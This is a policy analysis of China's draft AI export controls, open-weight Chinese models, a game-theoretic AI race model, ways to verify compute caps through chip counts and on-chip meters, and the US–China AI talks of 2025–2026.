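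### China's draft controls on AI exports

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft, open for public comment until November 15, covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control.

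According to 南风窗, the restrictions would cover any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, ranks among the world's ten most capable models, or was trained on data that China classes as important. The draft would ban some exports completely, including models trained on "core" national data and powerful agents built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure.

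The computing threshold is high for a company short of chips. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million days on one chip. The roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly uses would need almost five months, if all of them were as fast as an H100. The limit on parameters is easier to reach, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are all above it.

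Publishing a model largely frees it from the restrictions. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. This covers DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. In an official Q&A, the commerce ministry said that developers who want to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic license, usually as soon as they reported it. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs.

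The draft could still make unpublished models harder for outsiders to examine. A foreign institute could test a restricted model through a programming interface, but a Chinese developer might need a license to send the institute the model itself before release. Automatic licenses also give officials advance notice of each major release, and the ministry could later start reviewing applications instead of granting them automatically.

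The ministry says it wants to stop dangerous technology from spreading, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. This stated reason has little to do with chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also describes the draft as part of the competition with Washington, and reports that in July officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The United States has restricted models as well. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

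China also had this tool before the chip controls. It has revised its list of restricted technologies several times since 2001, and in August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The new draft therefore looks more like state control over a valuable technology than secrecy caused by a shortage of chips. The controls may have contributed by convincing officials that technology can be used against a rival, but China could plausibly have written the same draft without them.

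### What outsiders can learn from open-weight models

Secrecy about chips and staff hasn't extended to the models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by October 22, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), even though the United States had blacklisted Z.ai.

Once a model can be downloaded, outside researchers can read all the reasoning it writes before answering and examine its internal calculations without the developer's permission. They can study most leading American models only with the access the developers allow, and those developers usually hide or summarize the reasoning.

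The chip shortage may be one reason Chinese developers publish so much. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that companies with few chips struggle to serve users while they train the next model. If they publish a model, others can run it on their own chips. The controls may therefore have made Chinese companies more open about their models as well as more secretive about their hardware.

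Open weights give safety researchers only part of the information they need, because they don't show what data a developer used, which tests it ran before release or what went wrong inside the company. By the time researchers can study the weights, the developer can no longer recall them, because thousands of people have copied them. Anyone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so releasing the weights helps people who want to misuse the model as well as researchers.

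This openness depends on official tolerance. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the Chinese government may regulate open models differently according to their risk. If the rules barred developers from publishing the most capable models, foreign researchers could still test them for jailbreaks through an API but could no longer examine their internal workings.

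## Evidence on the prospects for international agreement

The United States and China could agree to cap the compute each uses for AI, or to hold back new models until they pass safety tests. If Chinese AI became more centralized, an agreement would have to cover fewer developers and inspectors would have fewer data centers to check, but Chinese officials might find it easier to hide what happens in them. The two countries have never signed such an agreement, so the evidence comes from a theoretical model of AI races, engineering research on how to verify compliance, and the record of talks so far.

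### More teams, more knowledge, more risk

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first published as a technical report in 2013, models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. In the full version of the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by reducing safety.

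A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever that team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

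s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, or s = μ ÷ (e × n)

With μ at 2 and full enmity, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. A team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. More rivals make it less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful.

The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
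|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

It is dangerous for teams to know their own strength, because a team that knows it is weak sees little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If the teams can also see each other's progress, a strong team with a close rival has to take risks too.

It can sometimes be safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to agree on limits. Inspectors who counted a country's chips without learning how good its models were would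 reduce this conflict between secrecy and trust, though a chip count still gives a rough idea of capability.

### When one team is a government

Several of the model's assumptions fail if a state backs one of the teams. In the model, all teams draw their capabilities from the same range. It doesn't account for a government pooling several companies' chips or cutting off a foreign rival's supply, as the United States has done.

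Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that enmity is the same between every pair of teams. Alibaba would presumably mind losing to DeepSeek much less than the Chinese government would mind losing to the United States. They left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A government that expected a rival's victory to end its rule might come close to that preference.

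A third assumption in the model, that teams choose their safety levels alone and can't make binding promises, is too pessimistic. A government can set a minimum safety level for all its developers and sign a treaty on their behalf. It doesn't have to own them, since every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public already has to meet the same testing standard. Fewer firms or more state shareholders would therefore add little to Beijing's ability to make a deal.

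### What a hidden third does to a cap

Centralization could matter more for checking compliance with a deal. If a country kept 1.5 million chips in 15 sites of 100,000 each, inspectors could visit every site in a few months. The same chips in 1,500 sites of 1,000 each would be much harder to check, and sites that small look like ordinary data centers from outside. The number of owners matters less than the number of sites, although purchase records are easier to check when fewer companies own the chips.

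Hidden chips are a bigger problem. If a country hides a share h of its compute and declares the rest, then

True total = declared total ÷ (1 − h)

Suppose a treaty caps each country at 2 million H100-equivalents, and China declares exactly that but hides a third of its total compute. Its true total would be 3 million, 50% above the cap.

The negotiators could lower the declared limit to 1.33 million, so that even a country hiding a third of its total would have no more than 2 million. But a country that declared everything would then be limited to 1.33 million while a cheater could have 2 million, so neither government would want to be the honest one. This problem arises even if nobody cheats, because a government that can't rule out a hidden third has to allow for one.

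A realistic estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 33% of the compute in China, based on Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figures for legally imported and Chinese-made chips. Across Epoch AI's range, the share runs from 18% to 54%. If owners declared none of the smuggled chips, the true total could be 1.2 to 2.2 times the declared one.

Owners of smuggled chips might declare them under a treaty, because selling such chips is legal in China and owners hide them mainly from the United States. The treaty could include an amnesty for chips registered by a certain date. The Chinese government may not know where all the chips are either, but it could find them more easily if a few large companies held most of them.

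Hidden chips would undermine a cap on the size of a single training run less than a cap on total compute. A million hidden H100s in one connected cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules, in about three days. But such a cluster would need more than a gigawatt of power, which is hard to hide. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to do the same run.

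China's own chips also make counting harder. Outsiders can estimate Nvidia's sales from its accounts, but Huawei publishes much less. According to Huxiu, Zhipu already runs models on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, and the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model on Chinese chips. As such chips replace Nvidia's, outsiders can learn less from American companies' records about how many chips China has in total.

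The two sides could also disagree about how to measure compute under the cap. Huxiu reports that Huawei's 910C reaches 30% to 35% of its peak speed in a very large training job, compared with 40% to 50% for the H100. At the midpoints of these ranges, Huawei chips with the combined peak speed of 2 million H100s would do the work of about 1.4 million. If the cap were based on peak speed, China could reasonably ask for a higher one.

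Concentrated chipmaking would help inspectors. If SMIC makes nearly all the advanced chips produced in China, inspectors at its factories could count them as they leave. They would miss smuggled chips, but they would cover the growing share of China's supply that is made domestically.

### Checks that chips can't yet do

Verification would be easier if chips reliably recorded the computations they run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews research from 2022 to 2026 and rates 20 proposed mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. They include meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits by itself.

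Some simpler checks already work when the owner cooperates. Cloud companies record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can recognize AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers haven't systematically tested this software against owners who disguise their workloads, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud companies.

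Power meters can reveal a large cluster, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared one. Neither method can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other information. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. A treaty that regularly led to false accusations might not last long.

A meter inside the chip would deal with many of these problems. In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip stop it from working once it has used up its licensed operations. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use fewer than 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks would therefore take up little space, but each would be physically exposed, and nobody has published a working prototype.

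Another design, called FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. This design would be easier to protect, but the whole system would depend on one component, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to use the counters already in an H100. Nvidia built them for finding faults, and owners can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat.

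Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. If the companies had started in April 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms by late 2031 at the earliest. Chips already in use, including nearly all those smuggled into China, would still lack the new hardware.

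A treaty may not need tamper-proof hardware. Ansari argues for seals and meters that reveal tampering, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use, which a state cannot break without leaving traces. Inspectors would still need to know that a facility exists and be able to enter it.

Trust is a problem even for hardware that works. Features that let a chip report on its owner or switch itself off resemble the back doors that China's internet regulator alleged were in the H20. The US Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). If the United States first uses such features to enforce export controls, Chinese officials will have more reason to refuse them in a treaty.

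### US–China talks in 2025 and 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much easier things than inspections. In February 2025, China and about sixty other countries signed a declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. That July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they suspended some trade restrictions for a year, including an American rule that extended the trade blacklist to listed companies' subsidiaries and new Chinese limits on rare earths. The main AI chip rules stayed in place.

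Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). AI safety and trade were closely linked in these contacts. Officials discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the leading American official on both, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

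In September the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House didn't define an incident in its fact sheet. The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version of the agreement still called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

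American officials set limits on the dialogue from the start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States asked the G20 not to govern AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent, however, said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

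The rule on remote access tested this cooperation within a week. The Commerce Department issued it on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

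The meeting went ahead anyway. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. He also said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that American developers needed to keep their lead.

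New chip restrictions therefore did not stop the two governments from making a promise about AI days later. But this promise was probably easy to make. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a similar principle for nuclear weapons in November 2024, few generals want to hand command to a machine, and Bessent described no way of checking compliance. A cap on compute would limit what both countries most want to build, so we can't infer from the Shenzhen agreement that chip controls wouldn't make a cap harder to agree on.

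Neither the US nor China joined that month's main multilateral declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, so it can't limit the race between them. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, The Next Web reported. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits.

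No published account of these talks suggests that the number of Chinese developers, or who owns them, affected the outcome. The talks were between governments, and the Chinese government can represent DeepSeek without owning more than a few percent of the company.

### Do chip controls buy time to slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI had started to speed up its own development and that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep pace. Under his proposal, each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

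Amodei wants the United States to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A larger lead would let American developers take more time without falling behind. Huxiu similarly reads his essay as a proposal in which the United States can slow down only if China can't catch up.

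The race model supports part of this argument. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that e is 1, the best American developer has a capability of 1.5 and the best Chinese one 1.2. The lead is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If chip controls cut the Chinese developer's capability to 0.9, the lead doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

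But if there is a second American company with a capability of 1.4, the leader is only 0.1 ahead of its nearest rival, the chance of disaster is 90%, and the controls make no difference. Amodei's argument therefore depends on American companies first agreeing to slow down together, which is the aim of his second step. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support.

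The argument depends on how far the best Chinese developer falls behind the American leader, not on how many developers China has or whether they are private or state-owned. Centralization could still weaken the effect, because a single developer with all of China's chips might not fall as far behind.

The controls also may not slow China as much as Amodei expects, and he has a commercial interest in them. Chatham House argues that the controls will largely fail on their own, because smugglers get around them and developers find ways to do more with fewer chips. It cites DeepSeek's cheap and competitive models as an example. But Moonshot's closed subscriptions suggest that the shortage does slow some Chinese companies, so Chatham House probably goes too far in saying that developers adapt rather than being held back.

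### Trust and a shared supply chain

Amodei accepts that an agreement would need to include China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for coordination with Beijing on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has also concluded that a real slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to agree.

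Critics doubt that the United States can restrict China and also win its cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for both China's cooperation and restrictions on the country. China's commerce ministry also attacked Amodei's essay, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). In the personal newsletter post *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agreed that democracies can't simply stop while China continues, but asked how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

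The two aims don't strictly contradict each other, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while the CoCom embargo was in force. But in the race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e), so an increase in enmity can cancel out the benefit of a larger lead. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the safety level is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If controls double both, to 0.6 and 1, the safety level is still 0.6. Nobody has measured how much the chip controls have changed either quantity, and China's distrust of the United States has many other causes.

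This objection doesn't depend on centralization either. The Chinese government complains that the United States is holding back Chinese industry, and it would make the same complaint if China had fifty AI developers. A more centralized industry might reduce the damage to trust if officials had better control over what their developers did, or increase it if Americans saw every Chinese developer as part of the state. There is no evidence on which would happen.

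The argument about supply chains has a firmer basis. A treaty that relied on meters in chips would be easiest to enforce if both countries bought their chips from the same few makers. Ansari warns that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for this only for a limited time, and that the necessary hardware may take about as long to develop. Chip controls shorten the period of concentration by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. Amodei's window of three to five years would end between 2029 and 2031, so the meters might become common only after the American lead he hopes for had peaked.

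Lifting the controls would not keep China using Nvidia's chips forever, and the offer of the H200 hasn't brought it back to them. Chatham House says American policy has been so erratic that even allies struggle to plan around it. To accept inspections in return for chips, China would have to believe, despite Washington's reversals over the H20, that the chips would keep coming.

If China completes a separate supply chain, a treaty would need Chinese chipmakers to install the meters and foreign inspectors to check them. This would be easier with only one or two chipmakers, and Huawei and SMIC already dominate Chinese production. The inspectors would still need Beijing's permission to enter the factories.
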